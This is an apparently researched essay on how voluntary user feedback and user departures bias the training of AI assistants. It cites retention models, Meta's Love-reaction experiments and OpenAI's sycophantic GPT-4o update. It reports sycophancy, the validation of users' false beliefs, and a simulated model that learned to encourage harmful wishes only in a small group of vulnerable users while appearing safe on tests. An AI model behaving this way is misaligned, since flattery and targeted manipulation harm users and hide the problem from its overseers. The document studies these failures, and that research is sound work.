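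Both patterns can appear in one product. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 answers are good. Five of the satisfied users write thanks, and 75 of the 250 dissatisfied users write a correction. Both groups use the thumbs buttons on 2% of answers, which gives 15 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down. The follow-ups are 94% negative, while the thumbs ratings are 75% positive. If the developer pools the two, 80% of the reactions are negative, because most of them are corrections.

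In Google's logs, different moments seem to prompt thumbs ratings and follow-up messages with clear sentiment. Of about 200 turns with a thumbs rating, only 32 also had such a follow-up. The two signals tended to agree on those 32.

### The channels compared

The directions in this table are tendencies, and a product's interface or typical tasks can reverse them.

| Channel | Who must still be present | Likely direction of bias | What silence may mean |
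|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective follow-up | Someone who noticed a fault and still hopes for a better answer | Towards failures, especially visible and fixable ones | Satisfied, gave up, fixed it alone or missed the error |
| Praise in a follow-up | Someone who is polite or wants more of the same | Misses most satisfaction and includes some tactical praise | Satisfied and busy, or dissatisfied |
| Regeneration | Someone who wants another version and doesn't need to explain why | Towards failures, except where users enjoy variety | Accepted the answer, typed a correction or left |
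| Copy | Someone with a use for the text elsewhere | Towards successes in writing and code | Read the answer on screen, or found it useless |
| Edit to a draft | Someone who means to use the draft and checks it | Towards faults in drafts that are worth saving | Approved the draft, never checked it or threw it away |
| Thumbs-up | Someone who knows about the button and feels like using it | Towards successes among willing users | Satisfied but saw no reason to click, or dissatisfied |
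| Thumbs-down | Someone annoyed who thinks that a click will help | Towards obvious failures | Satisfied, resigned or unaware of the button |
| Closing the window | Nobody | Unknown without other evidence | Got the answer, gave up, was interrupted or believed a mistake |

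## Repeated training after dissatisfied users leave

People who stop using an assistant give no further feedback, unlike those who close the window but may return and react to another answer. A developer who retrains on recent reactions therefore learns only from the people who stayed.

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers who are unhappy with a product can complain about it (voice) or stop using it (exit). A firm can learn what is wrong from a complaint, but an exit shows only that something is wrong. In one of his examples, a public school gets worse, and the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools. The school then loses the people who could have explained exactly what had gone wrong. Hirschman argued that a monopoly can be better in such cases, because the most demanding customers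 have to stay and complain.

An assistant can lose the users who correct it most in the same way. Suppose that 20 of 100 lawyers check every citation and correct 30% of the answers they get, while the other 80 correct 5%. If everyone asks equally often, users correct 10% of answers. If the 20 careful lawyers switch to another product, the correction rate falls to 5%, even though the answers have not improved.

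### Retraining on whoever remains

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens when a developer retrains many times on a changing set of users. Their users belong to groups, such as people with different accents who use the same speech recogniser. Each round has four steps:

1. The developer trains a model to minimise the average loss over everyone present, so each group counts in proportion to its size.
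2. Group k experiences an average loss R_k, which the researchers call its risk.
3. A fraction ν(R_k) of the group stays. This fraction falls as the risk rises.
4. b_k new users join the group.

If the group has λ_k users in one round, it has λ_k × ν(R_k) + b_k in the next.

In an invented example, an assistant has a single setting for answer length, from 0 (short) to 1 (long). At first, 800 users want 0 and 200 want 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and what they want. Average loss is lowest when the setting equals the minority's share of users, so the developer chooses 0.2. The loss is then 0.04 for the majority and 0.64 for the minority. Each round, the fraction of each group that stays is 0.9 − 0.4 × R, where R is the group's loss, and 80 majority users and 20 minority users join.

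| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share (and setting) | Majority who stay | Minority who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 20.0% | 88% | 64% |
| 2 | 787 | 149 | 15.9% | 89% | 62% |
| 3 | 781 | 112 | 12.5% | 89% | 59% |
| 4 | 778 | 86 | 10.0% | 90% | 58% |

The minority's share halves by the fourth round, even though a fifth of all newcomers belong to it. Each departure moves the setting further from what the remaining minority users want, so more of them leave. The developer's own measure, average loss, improves from 0.16 to 0.09 because fewer of these badly served users are left in the average, while the loss for the minority users who remain rises from 0.64 to 0.81.

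The example assumes that everyone reacts equally often. A minority that reacts more often can keep its share of users from falling. If minority users reacted four times as often as majority users, they would supply half of the reactions and the developer would choose a setting of 0.5. Both groups would then have a loss of 0.25 and leave at the same rate, so the minority would stay at 20%. If minority users reacted half as often as majority users, the setting would start at 0.11 and the minority's share would fall to 14.7% after one round.

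### When equal shares last

Two groups of the same size might seem safe, since the trained model has no reason to favour either. Whether the balance lasts depends on what happens after a small disturbance, such as a few extra departures from one group. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, for bowl-shaped (strongly convex) losses, equal shares with equal risks are unstable if

ρ > K × (1 − ν) / |ν′|.

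Here K is the number of groups, ν is the fraction of users who stay when shares are equal, and |ν′| is how steeply that fraction falls as risk rises. ρ measures how much a small change in the groups' shares changes their risks once the developer retrains, and it is large when the groups want very different things. High turnover makes the balance between groups more stable, because equal numbers of newcomers from each group keep restoring it.

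In the paper's example, one group wants the value −1 and the other wants 1, loss is squared distance, and the fraction of users who stay is e^(−R). When the groups are the same size, the model's value is 0 and both groups have a risk of 1. Then ρ is 4, above the threshold of about 3.4, so the balance is unstable. A small gap between the groups' sizes grows by about 10% per round. About 37% of the gap carries over because that fraction of users stays, and the change in the two groups' retention adds another 74% of the original gap. Eventually, the model serves only one group's preference.

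The result is worse if loss is plain distance rather than squared distance. The best single value is then the median, which jumps to one group's preference as soon as that group outnumbers the other by one, so no retention function can make equal shares stable. Training an assistant hard against a reward model can have a similar effect. With β = 0.1 in the objective described earlier, a style with 55.6% approval would appear in about 90% of answers.

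Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier for two groups that each started with 1,000 users and similar accuracy. Chance differences between the groups were enough to start the process, and in most runs one group lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds. A round lasts as long as users take to decide whether to stay, so releasing updates more often would not by itself speed up the decline.

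### Training for the worst-served group

The researchers' remedy is distributionally robust optimisation. The developer no longer minimises the average loss over the data as they are, but the average under the worst reweighting of the data within a permitted distance. To set that distance, the developer picks α_min, the smallest share of users that a group must have to be protected. The permitted distance, measured by the chi-square divergence, is

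r = (1/α_min − 1)².

Every group with at least that share of users corresponds to one of the permitted reweightings, so its risk cannot exceed the quantity that training minimises. The developer does not need to know which group each user belongs to. This would suit AI assistants, because their developers know little about most users.

The developer makes a small change to training, picking a threshold η and minimising the average of max(loss − η, 0)². Examples with a loss below η then contribute nothing, and the rest contribute the square of the amount by which their loss exceeds η. In the answer-length example with α_min at 20%, minimising the robust objective would give a setting of 0.5, where both groups have the same loss.

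Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method with an autocomplete system for tweets. They trained language models on tweets that an earlier study had classified as African-American English or Standard American English, in mixtures that were 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% African-American English. They trained one set with the usual average loss and another with the robust objective. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the system's help, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would use its suggestions for their own writing. The researchers used the 1,000 responses they collected to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink.

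The robust objective raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell only slightly for the other group. Workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. This is evidence that a different training objective can change whether people want to stay, but the researchers measured retention with a yes-or-no survey question rather than by observing who left. They also assigned dialects to workers at random instead of recruiting speakers of each, and they simulated the later rounds.

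Protecting the minority can also greatly reduce a product's total number of users. At a setting of 0.5 in the answer-length example, 20% of each group leaves each round, and the groups settle at 400 majority users and 100 minority users. Under the average objective, they settle at about 791 and 44. The robust objective therefore more than doubles the minority but leaves the product with 500 users instead of 835. Hashimoto and colleagues defend their objective by analogy with the philosopher John Rawls's view that institutions should favour the worst-off group, and acknowledge that critics of Rawls consider this too averse to risk.

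The robust objective is also vulnerable to noise, because it gives extra weight to examples with high loss, and a mislabelled or malicious reaction can have a very high loss. With α_min at 20%, the permitted distance is 16. If 2% of the records are wrong and have far higher losses than the rest, the worst reweighting can give them up to 58% of the total weight, even though the developer meant to protect only groups that make up at least 20% of the data. Ordinary robust statistics would discard such outliers, but that could also remove a real minority. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. This is a serious limitation for implicit feedback, since edits and follow-up messages contain many misleading signals.

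The method also needs some members of each group to remain in the data. Once a group's share approaches zero, no objective computed from those data can protect it, even one that reweights the remaining users.

### When departures reinforce themselves

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, identified a general condition under which one group's share of users keeps shrinking. The condition is that whenever a group's share rises, the retrained model retains more of that group and less of the other. They prove that, under this condition, if two groups start in the same proportions as their newcomers and are both growing, any initial difference in retention makes each group's share keep moving in the same direction in every later round.

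The condition holds in a common case, where the developer weights groups by size and users leave because of the same loss that training minimises. It fails when the same answers are best for both groups, because the trained model then doesn't depend on the mix of users. The loop is therefore more plausible for tone or length, where users' preferences can differ, than for arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues also give the ratio at which the groups settle when newcomers arrive at a constant rate. It equals the ratio of newcomers multiplied by the inverse ratio of departure rates. In the answer-length example, the majority has four times as many newcomers as the minority. In the long run, the majority loses 10.1% of its members per round and the minority loses 45.9%, so the ratio of majority to minority users is 4 × 45.9 / 10.1, or about 18 to 1, and the minority makes up 5.2% of users.

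The researchers then tested whether three common fairness rules would prevent the drift: giving both groups the same cut-off score, the same rate of favourable decisions, or the same rate of false positives. Under these rules, the groups' shares of users could still drift far from their shares of newcomers. Only equalising the loss that made people leave kept the shares in place. A developer who wants to stop a group from shrinking therefore has to know why its members leave. If Portuguese speakers quit because replies are slow, making answers equally accurate in every language won't keep them.

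In another version of the model, each group's makeup changes as its worst-served members leave, much as in Hirschman's school. Zhang and colleagues found that under some conditions this makes the larger group's advantage grow faster. All their experiments simulated the departures, even one that used real income data.

### Whether assistant users leave over bad answers

The most direct evidence comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person's reactions on their first day with the Meta AI chatbot predicted their activity 8 to 14 days later. The analysis controlled for several other factors, including how many prompts the person sent on the first day.

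| First-day reaction, 10 points higher | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| Share of Love reactions | +8% |
| Thumbs-up ratio | +5% |
| Thumbs-down ratio | −7% |

These differences are small. If half of users would otherwise stay, a thumbs-down ratio 10 points higher would correspond to about 48% staying. The result is also a correlation, and people who bring difficult requests may both dislike more answers and have less use for a chatbot, whatever its quality. It applies only to people who react, because a user who left on the first day without reacting has no thumbs-down to count. Han and colleagues do not say what the ratios are divided by, so it is hard to tell how unusual a 10-point difference is.

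Still, the direction matches the models' assumption, as does the weak correlation between sentiment and returning among Google's developers. Some people press thumbs-down and then leave, which suggests that exit and voice are not strict alternatives.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* found, by contrast, that undergraduates who got inconsistent answers from ChatGPT or statements of its limitations tended to keep using it for longer. One student continued through 141 turns of errors while trying to load a data file. Inconsistent answers were associated with an estimated 99% lower rate of quitting at any given time. Much of this association may arise because people who use ChatGPT for longer have more chances to see it fail. Students with an assignment due may also tolerate more failures than people who are free to stop.

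Heavy users seem to be the least likely to leave, at least among users of companion chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. Of those who answered the second survey, 108 had quit. People who had used the chatbot more intensively at the start had higher odds of continuing (odds ratio 1.95), but using it for companionship or disclosing personal information made no clear difference.

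If the same holds for general assistants, departures will increase the weight heavy users already have. In the earlier example with 1,000 users, heavy users supplied 81% of the reactions. If 90% of heavy users and 70% of light users stayed each round and nobody new joined, that share would reach 90% after three rounds.

### Switching between assistants

OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, and they stop using most models quickly. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that about 5% of the accounts that tried a model were still active on it in the twelfth week, with little difference between closed and open-weight models. But anyone who moved to a newer model from the same company counted as having left, and many developers were probably only testing models.

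A few early groups of users stayed much longer. According to *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, about 40% of users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using that model five months later. The study proposes that these models were the first to handle tasks that mattered to those users, who then built their systems around the models. If so, the users who remain to give feedback on an older model are mostly those whose needs it already meets.

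*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which ones they used, 82.4% used at least two. Most switchers came from ChatGPT, including 11 of the 14 people who had made Claude their main assistant and 18 of the 21 who had moved to Gemini. These numbers are small, and more people can leave ChatGPT because it has the most users.

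The survey's respondents complained most often about invented facts (22% of 170 responses), followed by refusals and content filters (15%), forgotten context (10%) and usage limits (9%). They were current users, and people who had quit may have had different complaints. Price could also lead users to leave. When asked about a hypothetical 25% increase, 20% of paying ChatGPT users said they would switch to a competitor and 14% said they would stop using AI tools. If a reward model is trained on reactions to answers, a departure over price or usage limits would not appear in its training data as dissatisfaction with any answer.

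People who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it (a correlation of 0.18). Awan and colleagues suggest this is because less satisfied users had already left. Their sample also underrepresents users who left, since they recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and nearly 80% of respondents used AI chat every day.

People who use several assistants can also stop using one of them for some tasks but not others. A programmer who dislikes an assistant's code may take coding questions to a rival but keep asking the first assistant for recipes. The account remains active, so the developer still counts the programmer as retained, but it no longer receives the programmer's reactions to its assistant's code. Hashimoto and colleagues' model would apply here if its groups were kinds of requests rather than kinds of people.

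### What slows the decline

A badly served group need not vanish, mainly because new users keep arriving. In the answer-length example, 20 new minority users per round are enough to keep the group at about 5%. This protection depends on newcomers not knowing how well the assistant will serve them. If the mix of newcomers matched the mix of current users, the minority's share would keep falling towards zero. Word of mouth could produce such a mix, and in Awan and colleagues' survey it was the strongest reason for adopting DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant.

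People with no good alternative tend to complain instead of leaving. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) found in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* that customers tweeted more at US airlines when service got worse, especially where one airline dominated the market. Assistants are usually easier to replace than airlines, so dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave without giving feedback that could improve the assistant. Employees whose company provides only one assistant are an exception, but if the developer does not train on business accounts, their corrections never reach the reward model.

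Some users also regard a particular model as irreplaceable. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studied Keep4o, a campaign to make OpenAI keep or restore its older model GPT-4o. Supporters said no other model was equivalent, and many described trust and emotional support developed over long use. A public campaign is a strong form of voice, but it takes place largely outside the product, where a system that learns from edits and follow-up messages would not detect it.

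Some users who leave later come back. *State of AI* shows that activity among users who first tried DeepSeek's R1 model in April 2025 rose about three months later, with a similar rise for another DeepSeek model. The study attributes this to users who tried competitors and found DeepSeek a better fit for their work, rather than to any update of the models. That explanation is a guess from the shape of the curves, and a change in price or availability could produce the same pattern. Returning users can give feedback again, which the simplest version of Hashimoto and colleagues' model leaves out.

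## What models trained on voluntary reactions have learned

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published evidence suggesting that the reactions users chose to leave on chatbots' answers favoured warmth or agreement, sometimes at the user's expense. One possible reason is that the people who react are unusual. Another is that most people respond well to warmth and agreement, whether or not they leave reactions. Weighting users' reactions differently could help with the first cause, but the second would remain even if everyone reacted equally often.

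### Meta's Love reactions

The work of Han and colleagues at Meta comes closest to a field experiment. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, called a Love reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Loves cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one to end a conversation warmly. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with new users continuing to use the chatbot.

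The researchers built a dataset of a million messages, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. They labeled a message positive if it received a Love and negative otherwise, so an answer that got no reaction counted as a negative example. Because Loves were so rare, they raised their share to 10% of the data. This multiplies the odds of a Love by about 111 for every kind of answer, so it shouldn't change which answers rank highest, and it doesn't change which users left the Loves.

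Labelling silence as negative brings people who never react into the data, but their preferences still don't affect the ranking. Suppose everyone receives the same number of warm and plain answers, and 10% of users leave a Love on 1% of the answers they like. These users like 80% of warm answers and 40% of plain ones. The other 90% never react. Warm answers then receive Loves 0.08% of the time and plain ones 0.04%, so the reward model learns to score warm answers higher. It would learn the same thing whether the silent users liked 80% of warm answers or 20%.

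Given one message that had received a Love reaction and one that hadn't, Meta's reward model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. But both checks measure how well it predicts the behaviour of people who leave Loves. The model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, which seldom receive Loves.

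The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They varied the weight for Love and kept the weights for helpfulness and safety the same. The helpfulness and safety scores came from reward models trained on expert annotators' judgments.

| Version | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Love weight | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
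|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues reported helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. The rate of safety violations also rose, from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both Love-trained versions.

The changes in Love reactions come from a live test in which Meta randomly assigned users to versions, and each version received at least a million prompts. Since the baseline rate was 0.1%, a rise of 28% means 28 more Loves per 100,000 messages. More than 99.8% of messages received no Love under any version, and the test does not show what users thought of those messages.

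The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% rise runs from under 1% to about 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true interval is probably wider. The 28% rise is much less likely to be due to chance.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes another weakness of live tests. A model can improve its score by changing what users ask for, without answering any given prompt better. In an invented example, companionship makes up 10% of messages and receives Loves 0.5% of the time, while everything else receives them 0.056% of the time. If a friendlier chatbot raised the share of companionship to about 16%, Loves would rise by 28% overall with no change in the rate for either kind of message. Han and colleagues did find increases within particular uses, so such a shift can't explain the whole result.

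### Warmer answers and early goodbyes

Training for Love reactions mostly changed the chatbot's tone. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. When a user thanked the chatbot, for instance, the baseline wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a Love-trained version wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity."

A warmer manner can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11 points when the prompt included a user's belief. Meta's training was different, but its loss of helpfulness is consistent with this result.

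The Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations. One replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts when they are about to leave.

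The goodbyes probably have more to do with when users react than with which users react. Even if every user left hearts equally often, the training data would over-represent the ends of conversations, and a model could still learn that messages that sound like endings are rewarded. Weighting users equally would not fix this, but comparing messages from the same stage of a conversation might.

Later work at Meta ran into the same problem. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several user signals, including Loves, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that such models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

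- Users often gave a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that had made it possible, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
- Users gave many thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score well by recognising the use instead of judging the answer.
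- The models paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues now use two of these models, which predict continuation and thumbs-up, only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. Trained annotators supply the main reward. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts a set of user behaviours instead of one reaction, which makes it easier to see when a model is exploiting one of them.

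The warmer tone is harder to explain than the goodbyes. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people already left the most of them. This could be because a small group of companionship users supplies most Love reactions and spends its time in those conversations. But the same pattern would appear if nearly everyone likes warmth when talking about a relationship and cares less about it when asking for a recipe.

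Han and colleagues do not report how many Loves each person left, or whether the additional Loves came from people who had left them before. Meta could check both in the data it already has. If many of the additional Loves came from people who had never left one, warmth would appeal to people outside the group that supplied the training data.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

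OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

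An added signal doesn't need much weight to have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 0.2 points above flattery, while the thumbs signal scores flattery 0.8 points above the correction. Flattery earns the higher total once the thumbs signal has more than 20% of the total weight. OpenAI does not give the weights it used or describe a comparison in which only the thumbs signal changed, so thumbs data are one suspected cause among several.

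OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The offline test results generally looked good, but none of the tests tracked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that the company overruled the team when live tests showed users kept coming back. According to The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success.

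Return rates include people who never rate anything. If the update made a random group of users more likely to return, it probably appealed to some of these silent users too. This is only weak evidence that typical users respond well to agreement, because OpenAI has not published the figures and a small group that returned much more often could raise the average. People may also return to a chatbot that is bad for them.

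Some users who dislike flattery may never record their dislike. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed the flattery, stopped chatting with the assistant and used it only for practical tasks. Later ratings of personal conversations would then come mostly from people who enjoyed the flattery or hadn't noticed it.

The strong attachment to GPT-4o among Keep4o's supporters seems unusual. When OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimates could be about 100,000 people. But many of the others may have switched because newer models were better at other things, not because they disliked GPT-4o's manner.

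As one of its planned remedies, OpenAI said it would sometimes let users opt in to an "alpha" phase and give feedback before a release. These volunteers may describe faults in useful detail, but they could be an unusual group, and their average opinion could be a poor guide to what other users think.

### Ratings of conversations that may disempower users

*Who's in Charge?* studies "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Anthropic's Claude, meaning that a conversation could lead people to believe falsehoods, hand over their moral judgments or let the assistant make personal decisions for them. In one severe pattern, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were stalking them. In another, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and said when to send them. Severe cases of the most common form occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

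Claude Opus 4.5 classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, and this held across subject areas.

Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief had above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values. Those signs often included expressions of regret, so low ratings would be expected, whereas someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory has no such reason to rate the conversation poorly.

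Selection could produce the higher ratings even if users liked these conversations less. Suppose users are satisfied with 75% of ordinary conversations but only 50% of flagged ones. Suppose also that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate ordinary conversations, but dissatisfied users tend to leave flagged ones, so satisfied users are four times as likely to rate those. Then 80% of the ratings on flagged conversations would be thumbs-up, compared with 75% on ordinary ones. The ratings are equally consistent with users in general liking validation. Nobody rated a version of the same conversation in which Claude disagreed, so the study can't show that validation caused the thumbs-up.

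The group of people who rate may also have changed. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, even within the subject areas where it was highest. The researchers suggest that more vulnerable people may have begun giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to reveal their problems. They also point out that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of those rated.

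Users' higher ratings for disempowering replies do not necessarily make a trained assistant more disempowering, because developers also use other evidence. In a separate test, the researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected among the replies using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Stronger selection did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The reward model therefore did not favour these replies as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

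### Different raters, different preferences

If the preference for agreement comes from unusual users, it should vary with who does the judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three public datasets of human choices between chatbot answers, using a language model to score how much each answer agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

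| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

When a user's moral claim was invalid, the website's voters favoured agreement far more than the recruited annotators did. Those voters are the group most like people who react voluntarily to an assistant, so the result fits the idea that self-selected raters reward agreement too much. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions for choosing between answers. The crowdworkers' overall gap was larger than the voters', which is the opposite of what self-selection alone would predict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends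 on who is asked, what examples they see and what they are asked to judge.

### When 2% of users are enough

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in an earlier simulation that a model can learn harmful behaviour from a small minority of users without applying it to everyone. The simulation trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few "gameable" users rewarded encouragement. The text describing each user contained clues to which kind they were.

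Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before the training. Adding safety data helped little, contrary to the researchers' expectations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The model learned to exploit the vulnerable 2% of users despite the other 98% because a model that can tell groups apart can learn a separate behaviour for each, as with the heavy and light users discussed earlier. Giving every user equal weight would not remove the problem, since a perfectly representative sample would still contain the 2%. The context that helps an assistant serve light users well can also help it exploit vulnerable users.

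The experiment is limited because its feedback came from a language model rather than real users, and the models it trained were small by today's standards. However, Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this kind of training. Williams and colleagues argue only that some minority of people could plausibly give such feedback.

Later research makes one part of this more plausible by showing that current models change how much they agree when they have information about a person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with prompts designed to elicit sycophancy and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profile affected the answers directly, without any further training on the user's reactions. No one appears to have shown that a small group's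 reactions taught a deployed assistant to treat that group differently.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies changes who supplies the reactions while keeping everything else the same. Meta varied the weight on Love but used one reward model throughout, OpenAI changed several things at once, and the Claude study only observed ratings. A company with user accounts could run that experiment in five steps.

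1. Build two training sets from the same log of Love reactions. In one, every Love counts equally. In the other, each person's Loves together count as one. The messages without Loves are identical in both.
2. Adjust the weights so that both sets have the same mix of requests and the same balance between early and late messages. Otherwise, the second set might contain less companionship chat, and a difference in topics could look like a difference between people.
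3. Match the amount of information. If 10,000 people left five Loves each and 50,000 left one each, equal weights per person would make the 100,000 Loves about as informative as 69,000 equally weighted ones. The researchers should therefore drop about 31,000 Loves at random from the first set.
4. Train a reward model on each set with identical settings, then use each to train an assistant. Repeat the process several times to see how much the results vary by chance.
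5. Have both reward models score the same pairs of answers, such as a warm and a plain reply, or one that agrees with a false claim and one that corrects it. Then assign users to the two assistants at random, and ask a random selection of them what they think.

If the second reward model rewarded warmth and agreement much less than the first, the people who react most would account for much of the effect. If both models rewarded them about equally, people who react often and those who react occasionally probably have similar tastes, and reweighting their feedback would change little.

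Even this experiment would leave out people who never react. At a rate of 0.1% per message, someone who receives 100 answers has about a 90% chance of leaving no Love reaction, and no weighting of the reactions can show what that person liked. To cover such people, the company would need a third training set of judgments from randomly chosen users, including people who had never left a Love reaction.

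## Choosing a target population and reweighting users

Before correcting for uneven reactions, a developer has to decide whose opinions the reward model should represent. Those people, or their interactions, are the target population. In the example with 1,000 users, approval of style A is 32.5% if each user counts equally, which favors style B, but 55.6% if each answer counts equally, which favors style A. More data would not show which weighting to use, because both figures are accurate.

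### Whose opinions should count

Counting each answer equally favours heavy users, and there is a good case for that. If an answer in the right style saves any reader one minute, using A throughout saves 10,850 minutes over the 19,500 answers, and using B saves 8,650. Heavy users are also harmed more when a model gets worse. They have seen more answers, which may help them notice subtle faults, and on Copilot they seemed to bring more definite tasks, which makes an answer easier to judge. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) goes further and proposes extra weight for very active users with unusual tastes, to stop a recommender system from promoting only what is already popular.

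Experienced users are not necessarily careful, though. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a way to estimate care directly. Users choose between answers from two models, one more powerful than the other, and the method infers who is paying attention from how often each person picks the more powerful model's answer. Only attentive users' choices go into training. This test can include light users and exclude heavy ones, but it may also exclude people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style.

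An answer may also be worth less to someone who has already received hundreds. Gupta and colleagues describe "infinite story demanders", who ask for variations on one story, sometimes for months. The hundredth version probably matters less to one of these users than an answer about a visa matters to someone who asks only that question.

Counting each user equally avoids this problem, and Shirali and colleagues regard it as the natural default. It is also harder to exploit, since a script that sends 10,000 requests from one account still counts as one user. Its weakness is that a person who tried the assistant once out of curiosity counts as much as one who depends on it at work.

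A developer could instead aim to represent the public, including people who do not use the product. Some of them may stay away because assistants suit other people better. Others are affected by assistants they don't use, like patients whose doctors sign notes that an assistant drafted. But non-users leave no reactions, and people who have never tried an assistant will find it hard to say how long they want its answers to be. They have a stronger claim to be represented in decisions about what an assistant should refuse to do than in decisions about how it should format a list.

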